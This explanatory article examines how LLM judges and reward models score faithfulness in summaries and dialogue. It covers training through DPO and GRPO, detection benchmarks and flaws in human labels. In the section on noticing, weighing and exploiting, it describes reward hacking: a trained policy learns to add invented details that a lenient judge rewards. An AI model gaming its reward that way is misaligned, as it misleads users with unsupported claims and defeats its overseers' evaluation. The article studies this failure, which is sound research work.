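# Do AI preference judges reward fluent but unfaithful outputs?

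## What judges are asked to do, and how their scores train models

An LLM judge, or simply a judge, is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers turned to judges because human grading is slow and costly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better, about as often as the people agreed with each other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that preference labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

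Some judges only rank finished systems. Others are used during training, where their scores determine which answers the model being trained (the policy) becomes more likely to produce. A judge that overlooks a made-up detail misranks a system in an evaluation, but in training it can teach the policy to make details up.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

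> Hartwell town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge. An inspection in March found rust in two of the bridge's supports. The council has not set a date for repairs.

Two models summarise it.

> Summary A: Hartwell's Mill Lane footbridge, built in 1887, is to close after an inspection found rust in two of its supports, with no date yet for repairs.

> Summary B: The council voted to close the Mill Lane footbridge. An inspection found rust in two supports. There is no date for repairs.

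Summary A reads better, but it is unfaithful because it gives a construction date that the article neither states nor implies. An output is faithful when its source supports everything in it, whether the source is a document, a set of retrieved passages or the earlier part of a conversation. "Built in 1887" is therefore an unsupported claim. It is also a confident hallucination, because summary A gives the date without a hedge such as "possibly" or "reportedly".

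The bridge may have gone up in 1887, and the model may have learned the date from a local history page during its original training. The claim would then be factual, because factuality depends on the world and not on the source, but summary A would still be unfaithful. Summary B would be faithful but wrong if the inspectors found rust in three supports and the reporter miscounted, because it repeats the reporter's number.

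Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found the same split in real summaries. Three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, some written by models and some by the BBC's own journalists. More than 70% contained something the article did not support, and the journalists did no better than the models. One article about a London mayoral election never gave the year, and the journalist and one of the models both correctly added "2016". However, over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found instead that much unsupported content was true and could supply useful background. The share that is true presumably depends on how much factual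 knowledge the model has. Today's models have far more than those of 2020, so the details they add are more likely to be true, and readers have less reason to be suspicious of them.

Whether a true addition counts as a fault is a matter of dispute. Maynez and colleagues would accept it if it makes the summary better. Someone summarising a contract or a patient's notes would probably not. The strict standard does have a practical advantage, which Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out: a checker can validate a summary with nothing but its source, while an open question needs a known right answer. (Their own definition of faithfulness covers agreement with either one, a looser usage that turns up often in this literature.)

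### Five kinds of judge

In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish judging overall quality from judging reliability, which includes faithfulness. A preference judge gives an overall verdict, while a faithfulness judge checks only whether the source supports the output. They note that developers often ask only for the overall verdict when evaluating summaries.

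| Judge | What goes in | What comes out | Does it see the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model scoring one answer | Instructions, the question, one answer | A score, often from 1 to 10 | Only if the prompt includes it |
| Prompted model comparing two answers | Instructions, the question, both answers | A winner or a tie | Only if the prompt includes it |
| Reward model | The prompt and one answer | One number on no fixed scale | Only if the prompt includes it |
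| Entailment checker | A passage and one sentence | A support score, cut into supported or unsupported | Yes, always |
| Claim-verification pipeline | An answer and a body of evidence | The share of claims with support | Only if the source serves as the evidence |

The prompted judges are ordinary chat models with grading instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample scoring prompt in which the judge sees the question and the answer and gives a mark out of ten for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints as its example a comparison prompt from Zheng and colleagues, which lists six qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is one of the six, and summary A's date gives it the edge over summary B on level of detail.

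Neither template has a slot for a source document. This does little harm in summarising tasks, because the question normally includes the article. Lee and colleagues, for example, showed their judge the original post with both candidate summaries, recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2", then swapped the order and averaged the two results. But when a system answers from retrieved passages, the evaluator has to add them to the judge's prompt. Without them, the judge can only check the answer against its general knowledge, which at best tests factuality.

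Some prompted judges use a rubric. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns True or False. Each criterion has a weight. A developer could check for faithfulness by adding the criterion "every claim appears in the article", but how much this helps depends on its weight relative to the other criteria.

A reward model learns from examples instead of instructions. Its developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and train a language model with a modified final layer to return a number $r$ for each answer. Training minimises

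$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability. Only the difference counts, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Nor does anyone tell the model why the chosen answers won. If annotators tended to pick the smoother summary without opening the article, the reward will track smoothness.

Many newer reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) classes these "generative" reward models separately from prompted judges and the older reward models that output a single number. Generative reward models are now used in large-scale training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, the company stopped using single-number reward models on tasks that are hard to verify. Instead,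 the model being trained grades answers against rubrics, and training improves both its grading and its writing.

An entailment checker has a much narrower task. It estimates whether a passage implies a sentence, and it is not given the question. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small checker that scores each pair of document and sentence and, by default, counts any score above 0.5 as supported. It has no separate category for contradiction. The footbridge article omits the date, so 1887 is marked "unsupported", just as it would be if the article contradicted it. Such a checker does not measure whether a summary is good. Maynez and colleagues warn that a summary that copied the article's first sentence would always pass.

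Claim verification splits an answer into individual claims and checks each one. The best-known version is *FActScore* (2023). *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source rebuild, describes the method in two steps. The first extracts "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and the second checks each fact against a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that are supported. Summary A yields four claims (the bridge is to close, it dates from 1887, an inspection found rust in two supports, there is no repair date) and scores 3 out of 4. Even short texts can require many checks. In an example from *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

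Such a pipeline measures faithfulness when it checks summaries against the newspaper article. If it uses an encyclopedia as evidence instead, it comes closer to measuring factuality, and summary A may get a perfect score.

### From a score to a changed model

A judge's verdicts reach the policy by two main routes. The simpler one is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. A model writes two answers to each prompt, a person or a judge picks the winner, and the resulting pairs form a fixed dataset. No separate reward model is necessary. Instead, each answer has an implicit score $s$, which measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began:

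$$s(\text{answer}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the answer in response to the prompt, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near that start. Training then minimises the same loss as for a reward model, with $s$ in place of $r$:

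$$-\log \sigma\big(s(\text{winner}) - s(\text{loser})\big)$$ The effect is to make winners more likely relative to losers, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. If the judge picked summary A, the whole of summary A gains on summary B, date included. The pair has no way of recording that A won in spite of the date.

The other route is online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the judge gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

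$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. An answer below the average becomes less likely. Take four summaries of the footbridge article, scored out of ten by a judge that enjoys summary A:

| Summary | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the date | 8 | +1.41 |
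| B, plain | 6 | 0 |
| Another plain one | 6 | 0 |
| A clumsy one | 4 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so "built in 1887" gets the same push as the good phrasing around it. Summary B, whose only fault is plainness, has an advantage of zero and gets no push.

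Only score differences within the group affect training. If all four summaries had scored 8, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the judge. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards that combine a judge's score with an automatic test. When the judge's score is the same across a group, the ranking depends only on the test. One variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it still subtracts the average.

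*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so its scores mean little once the policy moves far from such text. The penalty also preserves variety. However, it depends on distance rather than truth, so it penalizes a step towards inventing dates no more than an equally large step towards leaving them out. Some recent methods omit the penalty, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which drops it for simplicity and to save memory.

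The same judge can be used for evaluation and training without any adjustment. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a rubric score between 0 and 1 to pick the better of two answers in one experiment and directly as the GRPO reward in another. Lee and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tried two methods. In the indirect method, the judge labelled pairs of answers and a reward model learned from the labels. In the direct method, the reward was the average of the possible scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

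### Noticing, weighing and exploiting

When most outputs are faithful, plain accuracy overrates a faithfulness judge that passes everything. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful and 10 are not. A judge that passes all of them is right 90% of the time. A judge that passes 81 of the faithful summaries and catches 6 of the unfaithful ones is more useful, but it is right only 87% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faithful outputs passed and the share of unfaithful outputs caught. The first judge then scores 50%, which is chance level, and the second scores 75%.

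The usual measure of the policy is its hallucination rate, the share of claims, or of whole answers, that are wrong or unsupported. The choice of unit makes a large difference, since summary A has a rate of 25% by claims but counts as one failed answer. A model can also lower its rate by writing less or by abstaining, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to assert something. *FActScore*, for example, counts only the answers a model gives and ignores what they omit. A fall in the hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how much the model still answers.

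These measures help to separate three questions. The first is whether the judge detects unsupported claims, which can be tested by giving it the article and summary A, asking whether the article supports every claim, and calculating its balanced accuracy over many such cases. The second is whether detection changes the verdict. A judge that identifies the unsupported date when asked about support may still choose summary A when asked which summary is better, so this question requires a test on pairs like A and B. The third is whether the policy learns to exploit these failures, which requires measuring its hallucination rate before and after training. If the reward rises while the quality it should represent does not, the policy is reward hacking. A judge that misses invented dates rewards the policy for adding more if it also favors detail, but not if the dates have no other effect on its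 scores.

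## How well judges detect unsupported claims in summaries

The first automatic scores for summaries counted words. ROUGE, still widely used, measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a reference text, so a summary that wrongly says "the council voted not to close the footbridge" scores almost as well as a correct one. Malin and colleagues cite several studies that found such scores a poor guide to factual correctness. Around 2020 researchers turned to question answering. One model wrote questions about the summary, a second answered them once from the summary and once from the article, and the score was the share of answers that matched. The question "When was the bridge built?" would have exposed the unsupported claim in summary A, because the article doesn't give a date. But a vague question or a mistake by the second model could make the score wrong. Early entailment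 checkers had few labelled summaries to learn from, so they relied on models trained on pairs of short texts.

Prompted language models have since outperformed most of these methods. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as faithfulness judges, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini at its "high" setting. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search.) The table gives both models' balanced accuracy.

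| Test set | Contents | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | News summaries by models older than ChatGPT | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and others | 82.6% | 79.8% |
| TofuEval | Summaries of meetings | 76.3% | 69.2% |
| FaithBench | Summaries that divided earlier detectors | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| FaithBench, with annotated examples in the prompt | The same summaries | 79.5% | 84.0% |

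Detection performance doesn't depend only on model size. A version of MiniCheck, a specialised entailment checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 79% to 80% on each of the first three sets but 56% on FaithBench.

### The cases that divide detectors

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* to collect summaries that judges find difficult. They took data from Vectara's public leaderboard, in which many models summarise the same passages, and picked ten models from eight families. They then ran five popular detectors, including GPT-4o, and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing garbled passages, they had 75 passages and 750 summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words in each summary.

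They chose from three labels. "Unwanted" covers anything that contradicts the passage, and any addition that neither the passage nor real-world facts support. "Benign" covers claims that are not in the passage but that a reader would accept because they are true or follow from common sense. "Questionable" covers cases on which people would reasonably disagree. If the Hartwell footbridge dates from 1887, summary A's only fault is benign; otherwise it is unwanted.

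Bao and colleagues gave each summary its worst label and counted benign summaries as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful. On that scoring, the best detector was RAGAS, a claim-verification pipeline that used GPT-4o to check the claims, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged the whole summary at once, and most of the specialised detectors were closer to chance. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labelled consistent.

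These figures are a poor guide to how often a judge is right on an ordinary summary. When five detectors split three to two, at least two of them must be wrong. Selecting for such splits therefore rules out a high average score for those five, and it removes the easy cases that would have raised other judges' scores. Bao and colleagues warn about this themselves. But the disputed summaries are hard for judges in general, not just for those five. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini had no part in the selection and still scored only about 60% with the better of two prompts.

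Tamber and colleagues then tested FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge annotated examples. Each FaithBench passage has ten summaries, and when the model judges one, it also sees the other nine with the annotators' marks, labels and references to the source. This raised GPT-4o's score from 65.9% to 79.5% and o3-mini-high's from 68.8% to 84.0%. These results exclude benign and questionable summaries, so they should be compared with the unaided scores in the table, not with the 62.3%. With the examples, o3-mini-high caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones.

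As Tamber and colleagues put more annotated examples in the prompt, the judge caught a clearly larger share of unfaithful summaries but passed a slightly smaller share of faithful ones. Presumably the examples show the judge which parts of a particular article models tend to get wrong and how strict the annotators were. If four other summaries of an article contain the same invented date, and it is marked as an error in each, the judge can easily spot it in a fifth. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles much better than a training run on millions of new ones.

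### Newer judges

GPT-4o and o3-mini are well behind today's models. Google tested some of their successors for its FACTS Grounding benchmark, in which models write long answers, including summaries, from documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, trying both an old prompt and a slightly modified one. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

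| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 | 75.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 70.1% |

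Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest plain accuracy, although it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

The prompt also mattered more than the model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4o. The new prompt more than doubled the number of ungrounded responses GPT-5 caught, but it also produced nearly four times as many false alarms. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same change reduced the number caught from 23 to 7. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

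Results on older news summaries look much better. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the unsupported words in two standard datasets, SummEval and QAGS-C, with little or no reasoning time. Both models agreed with the original human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries. This is a modest result on SummEval, where 82% of the summaries are faithful, because a judge that called every summary faithful would score 82%. The 86% to 88% agreement on QAGS-C is a good result, since more than half of its summaries are unfaithful.

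Among the 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human faithfulness labels in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), both on the 540 outputs used to tune the judge's prompt and on 108 held-out outputs. The researchers used Kimi for the study because Claude Opus 5 cost too much to run on everything. Anyone who needs a verdict on every sample in a training run faces the same trade-off, and the judge they use is often not the best one available.

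### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good judge raises many false alarms when most summaries are faithful. Suppose a judge catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and passes 80% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. It reads 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are unfaithful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Faithful | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

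Only 70 of the 250 flags (28%) are right. If half of the 1,000 summaries had been unfaithful, the same judge would have flagged 450 and been right about 350 of them (78%). Its flags are right less often in the first case because fewer of the summaries are unfaithful. GPT-5's result in the FACTS test has the same cause. It caught about two thirds of the ungrounded responses, but only 40% of its flags were right.

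A pass is more informative than a flag. Of the 750 summaries that the judge passed, 30 are unfaithful, so keeping only the passed summaries cuts the unfaithful share from 10% to 4%. This also discards 180 faithful summaries, which a developer with plenty of summaries may accept. Someone who sends every flagged summary to a human reviewer will probably be less satisfied, since nearly three in four of them are faithful.

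False alarms also distort hallucination rates. The judge in the example flags 25% of the summaries when the true rate is 10%. In general, if a share $p$ of the summaries is unfaithful, it flags

$$0.7p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$$

This judge would give a perfectly faithful model a hallucination rate of 20%, and would measure a true ten-point gap between two models as five points. With GPT-5's error rates in the FACTS test, the same gap would shrink to about four points. People found 21% of the responses in that test ungrounded, whereas GPT-5 flagged 36% and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 23%.

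Leaderboards publish this kind of flag rate. Vectara scores summaries of more than 7,700 articles with its own detector, HHEM. When it launched the current version of its leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. A May 2026 copy of the table on CodingFleet's blog (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. FACTS Grounding counts a response as a success only if the source supports it and it also addresses the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro led that benchmark with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The true rates at which frontier models misreport their sources could be well below the flag rates, or above them if the detectors miss many unsupported claims.

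### Which errors get through

Details that are true but absent from the source are especially easy to miss. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding short descriptions to names in correct news summaries. Each description was either correct and taken from Wikidata ("Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom") or belonged to something else ("Belfast, a city in America"). The judge had to sort the summaries into three groups: no hallucination, a true addition, or a false one. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46, against 0.32 for guessing.

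To find out why, Qi and colleagues read 30 of the errors GPT-4o made when it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, it had answered "no hallucination" because it relied on prior knowledge or treated the planted description as part of the article. Searching the article for evidence on each claim, then searching an outside knowledge base for whatever was missing, corrected 11 of the 19 but made the judge less accurate on the other two groups. Larger models did better only up to a point. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 72-billion-parameter version had no consistent advantage over the 32-billion-parameter one.

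The planted phrases are artificial, but FaithJudge had the same difficulty with real summaries. Even with annotated examples, o3-mini-high passed 50 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign. Those 50 would count as correct under FaithBench's scoring but as misses under the strict standard. Extensive world knowledge puts a judge at a disadvantage here, because fewer unsupported claims look out of place.

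Small distortions are even harder to detect, for people as well as judges. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models on three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. When told to stick to the material, the models rarely invented facts, but they did overstate what it said. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a score of exactly 6.5 for everyone, and a statement that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "no". Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched his on 20 and those of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22, and most disagreements were about whether an otherwise correct answer had overstated the source. On a second look, he decided that Haiku had missed three exaggerations and that he had wrongly flagged three fair paraphrases. This is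 a very small sample from one labeller, but judges could plausibly miss such exaggerations because the claim can match the source in everything except a dropped qualifier such as "most".

Long sources also make it harder for judges to find the relevant passage. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, combined eight sets of human-annotated summaries of reports, scientific papers, stories and groups of news articles. With the full source in its prompt, GPT-4o averaged a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, ranging from 52.2% on one collection of news articles to 80.1% on medical papers.

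Wan and colleagues also rearranged the sources. They measured how similar each document or section was to the summary, then put the most similar ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Reordering doesn't change the correct verdict, but it shifted the judge's accuracy by up to 7.8 points from its score on the original order. The largest shift came on news collections whose documents were already in random order, so disrupting the narrative cannot explain it. Averaged over the five sets they rearranged, accuracy was lowest with the most similar material in the middle, at 61.7%, compared with 63.3% at the beginning and 63.1% at the end. The pattern varied between sets, and differences this small on a few hundred summaries could partly be noise.

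The proposed remedy is to compare each summary sentence with one document at a time and keep the highest score. On average, this was nearly as accurate as using the full source (63.3%), and the order of the documents no longer matters. Its drawback is that when a sentence combines facts from two documents, neither document supports the whole sentence.

### When a different judge picks a different winner

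If a judge made the same proportion of mistakes on every model's summaries, it would shrink the gaps between models but rank them in the same order. The blind spots above make such uniform mistakes unlikely. A model that tends to add true background missing from the source will score higher with a judge that overlooks such additions than with a stricter one.

Model rankings in FaithBench depend on which of its human labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 48% of its summaries affected. When benign and questionable hallucinations also counted, the figure was 83% and it dropped to seventh. Using all three labels, Tamber and colleagues checked how many of the 45 possible pairs of models an automatic judge ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. FaithJudge reversed six pairs, while HHEM, the detector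 behind Vectara's original leaderboard, reversed 16.

They also had three models judge the same 511 responses from each of several models, covering summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. o3-mini-high flagged 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses as hallucinated and 64 of its own. Llama 4 Maverick also flagged fewer of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses, 71 against 94 for o3-mini-high. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed the order, flagging 29 of o3-mini-high's responses and 31 of its own. Because the count for o3-mini-high ranged from 29 to 94 depending on the judge, a developer who switched judges could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

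In Mohammadi's pilot, whether there was a clear difference between two models depended on the judge. He compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, counting the parts of each question that a model either answered purely from the material or rightly left unanswered. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku was ahead by ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, Haiku was behind by two points, with an interval from −11 to 8. Sonnet was much stricter with both models, but more so with Haiku. The share of covered parts judged to have an unsupported addition rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku and from 26% to 41% for Llama. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, or its answers may simply contain more of the subtle additions that a weaker judge misses. The pilot's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Haiku's original lead was fragile,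 since it came from 30 test cases and its interval nearly included zero, but many published comparisons rely on one judge and a gap of that size.

### How good are the human labels?

All of these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. Many test sets have only a single verdict on each whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether the people who gave those verdicts had followed the rule that one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a summary.

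Zhang and colleagues had five open models label every sentence in four test sets as faithful or unfaithful, then checked whether human verdicts on the summaries correlated better with the minimum or the mean of the sentence scores. If a summary has two faithful sentences, scored 1, and one unfaithful sentence, scored 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. A strict rule uses the minimum and fails the summary, while an annotator who goes by overall impression behaves more like the mean and passes it. On two of the test sets, the mean correlated better for all five models. On the other two, it was narrowly ahead or tied for most of them.

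False alarms by the model could also make the mean look better than the minimum, even if the annotators had been strict, because a single one reduces the minimum to zero but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes per sentence their test could tolerate and had a person label 492 sentences. All five models' error rates were within that limit.

Rereading the summaries gives more direct evidence that people labelled some unfaithful ones as faithful. Zhang and colleagues picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries in the four sets. A reviewer checked up to 25 of them from each set and found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five models were unfaithful. The 40% figure is from the part of AggreFact that does not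 use CNN and Daily Mail articles, so these errors affect one of the standard tests for judges.

Atasoy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reviewing cases where their two judges and the original labels did not all agree. In 44 of these, both judges had found a hallucination in a summary labelled faithful, and the reviewers sided with the judges in 43. That figure probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because the reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could see the judges' reasons, and specific objections are persuasive. When both judges passed a summary labelled unfaithful, the reviewers agreed with them less often, in 27 of 40 cases.

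Labelling errors of this kind penalise strict judges. If 10% of the summaries labelled faithful contain a mistake the annotators let through, and every "unfaithful" label is correct, a perfect judge would pass only 90% of the summaries labelled faithful, and its balanced accuracy would be 95%. A judge that tolerated the same small mistakes as the annotators would score 100%. When two judges score a few points apart on such a test, the lower-scoring one may be better at detecting errors. Training a judge on these labels may also teach it to pass summaries that are only mostly correct.

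FaithBench is less exposed to this, because its annotators marked individual phrases and the worst one decided the label. But the annotators had trouble agreeing, and some first-round scores on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, were as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, agreement on clear cases rose to 0.75, but it was only 0.58 when questionable summaries were a separate class. Tamber and colleagues also found outright mistakes in the labels, so some of FaithJudge's remaining 16 points of error may be due to the annotators.

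Asking experts to label more carefully the first time is probably not enough. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests fact-checkers on claims from long AI-written research reports, instead lets people challenge and revise the benchmark's labels before scoring anyone on it. After three further rounds of this auditing, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. They were better at reviewing disputed labels than at labeling claims from scratch.

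## How well judges detect unsupported claims in dialogue

A judge checking a summary compares it with one article, but a reply in a conversation may draw on a retrieved document, an earlier turn or general knowledge, and the judge has to work out which. Much of a conversation, such as greetings, questions and opinions, needs no support. In *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote nearly 12,000 podcast-style dialogues from news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled every turn and found something worth checking in only 60% of turns.

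A judge that can't see the earlier turns of a conversation can miss an error completely. Suppose a reader gives a chatbot an article reporting that inspectors found rust in two of the Mill Lane footbridge's supports in March, and asks whether the Station Road footbridge will stay open. The chatbot answers, correctly, that the article doesn't mention that bridge. The reader then asks, "Has it been inspected?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, in March. The inspectors found rust in two of its supports." A judge that sees only the article and this reply will find every detail in the article. But "it" means the Station Road bridge, so the whole reply is unsupported.

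Later turns can also build on an earlier mistake. If the chatbot's first reply wrongly dates the Mill Lane bridge to 1887 and its third calls the bridge nearly 140 years old, the third reply is consistent with the conversation. A judge that accepts earlier turns as evidence has to distinguish the supported ones from the unsupported ones.

Some dialogues are easy to check despite these problems. When Chun and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a dialogue and its source article, its verdicts matched 92.1% of the labels on whether a turn was true, false or impossible to settle from the article. However, most of the dialogues came from articles with planted errors, and only about one in six of the faulty turns went beyond the original article, as the 1887 date does. The rest contradicted it.

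### VISTA, step by step

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, designed a claim-verification pipeline for conversations in which a system answers from retrieved documents. It works through the assistant's turns in order, and a language model carries out the first three steps:

1. The model reads the turn together with the conversation so far and lists every claim in it, including things the turn takes for granted. It replaces words like "it" with what they refer to. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the assistant knew.
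2. The model checks each claim against the document retrieved for that turn and against a store of claims from earlier turns. A claim passes only if one of these directly supports it.
3. The model sorts the remaining claims into four classes: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experiences) and abstention.
4. The pipeline adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and leaves out the rest. It keeps opinions because a later turn may contradict them.

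In the footbridge conversation, step 1 should turn the last reply into claims about the Station Road bridge. Those claims would fail step 2, and step 3 should class them as lacking evidence. The 1887 date would never enter the store, so it couldn't support the later claim about the bridge's age. But if step 2 passed the date by mistake, the store would support the error in every later turn.

The store also lets a reply rely on what the assistant established earlier. In one FaithDial conversation, the assistant compared Elvis, the king of rock and roll, with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The document for that turn covered only Jackson. The claim about Elvis passed because the store contained it from a previous turn.

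By default, step 2 does not use the conversation as evidence, and the store holds only the assistant's claims. If a user says she lives in Hartwell and the assistant repeats it, the pipeline may therefore find no support for the assistant's statement, even though it is faithful.

### Results on four test sets

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a judge that gave one verdict on the whole turn. They used four sets of labelled conversations. FaithDial has 2,229 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats in which one person could consult Wikipedia passages. BEGIN has 500 replies that the older models GPT-2 and T5 wrote for such chats. AIS has 500 replies from a mix of such chats and conversational question answering. FADE has 639 turns with replies by GPT-2, based on a database of linked facts. The table gives plain accuracy at deciding whether a turn contains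 anything unsupported. The same model ran all three methods.

| Test set | GPT-5: plain judge | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: VISTA | Mistral 7B: plain judge | Mistral 7B: FActScore | Mistral 7B: VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 57.4% | 59.2% | 60.2% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| BEGIN | 70.0% | 71.0% | 87.2% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 72.0% |
| FaithDial | 64.7% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 72.0% |
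| FADE | 59.5% | 59.9% | 63.4% | 41.6% | 45.9% | 66.0% |

The small Mistral model with VISTA scored higher than GPT-5 as a plain judge on all four sets, though only narrowly on AIS and BEGIN. GPT-5's own gain from VISTA on AIS was not statistically significant. Of the eight models tested, only Llama 70B did better as a plain judge than with VISTA on any set, and it did so slightly on BEGIN and FaithDial.

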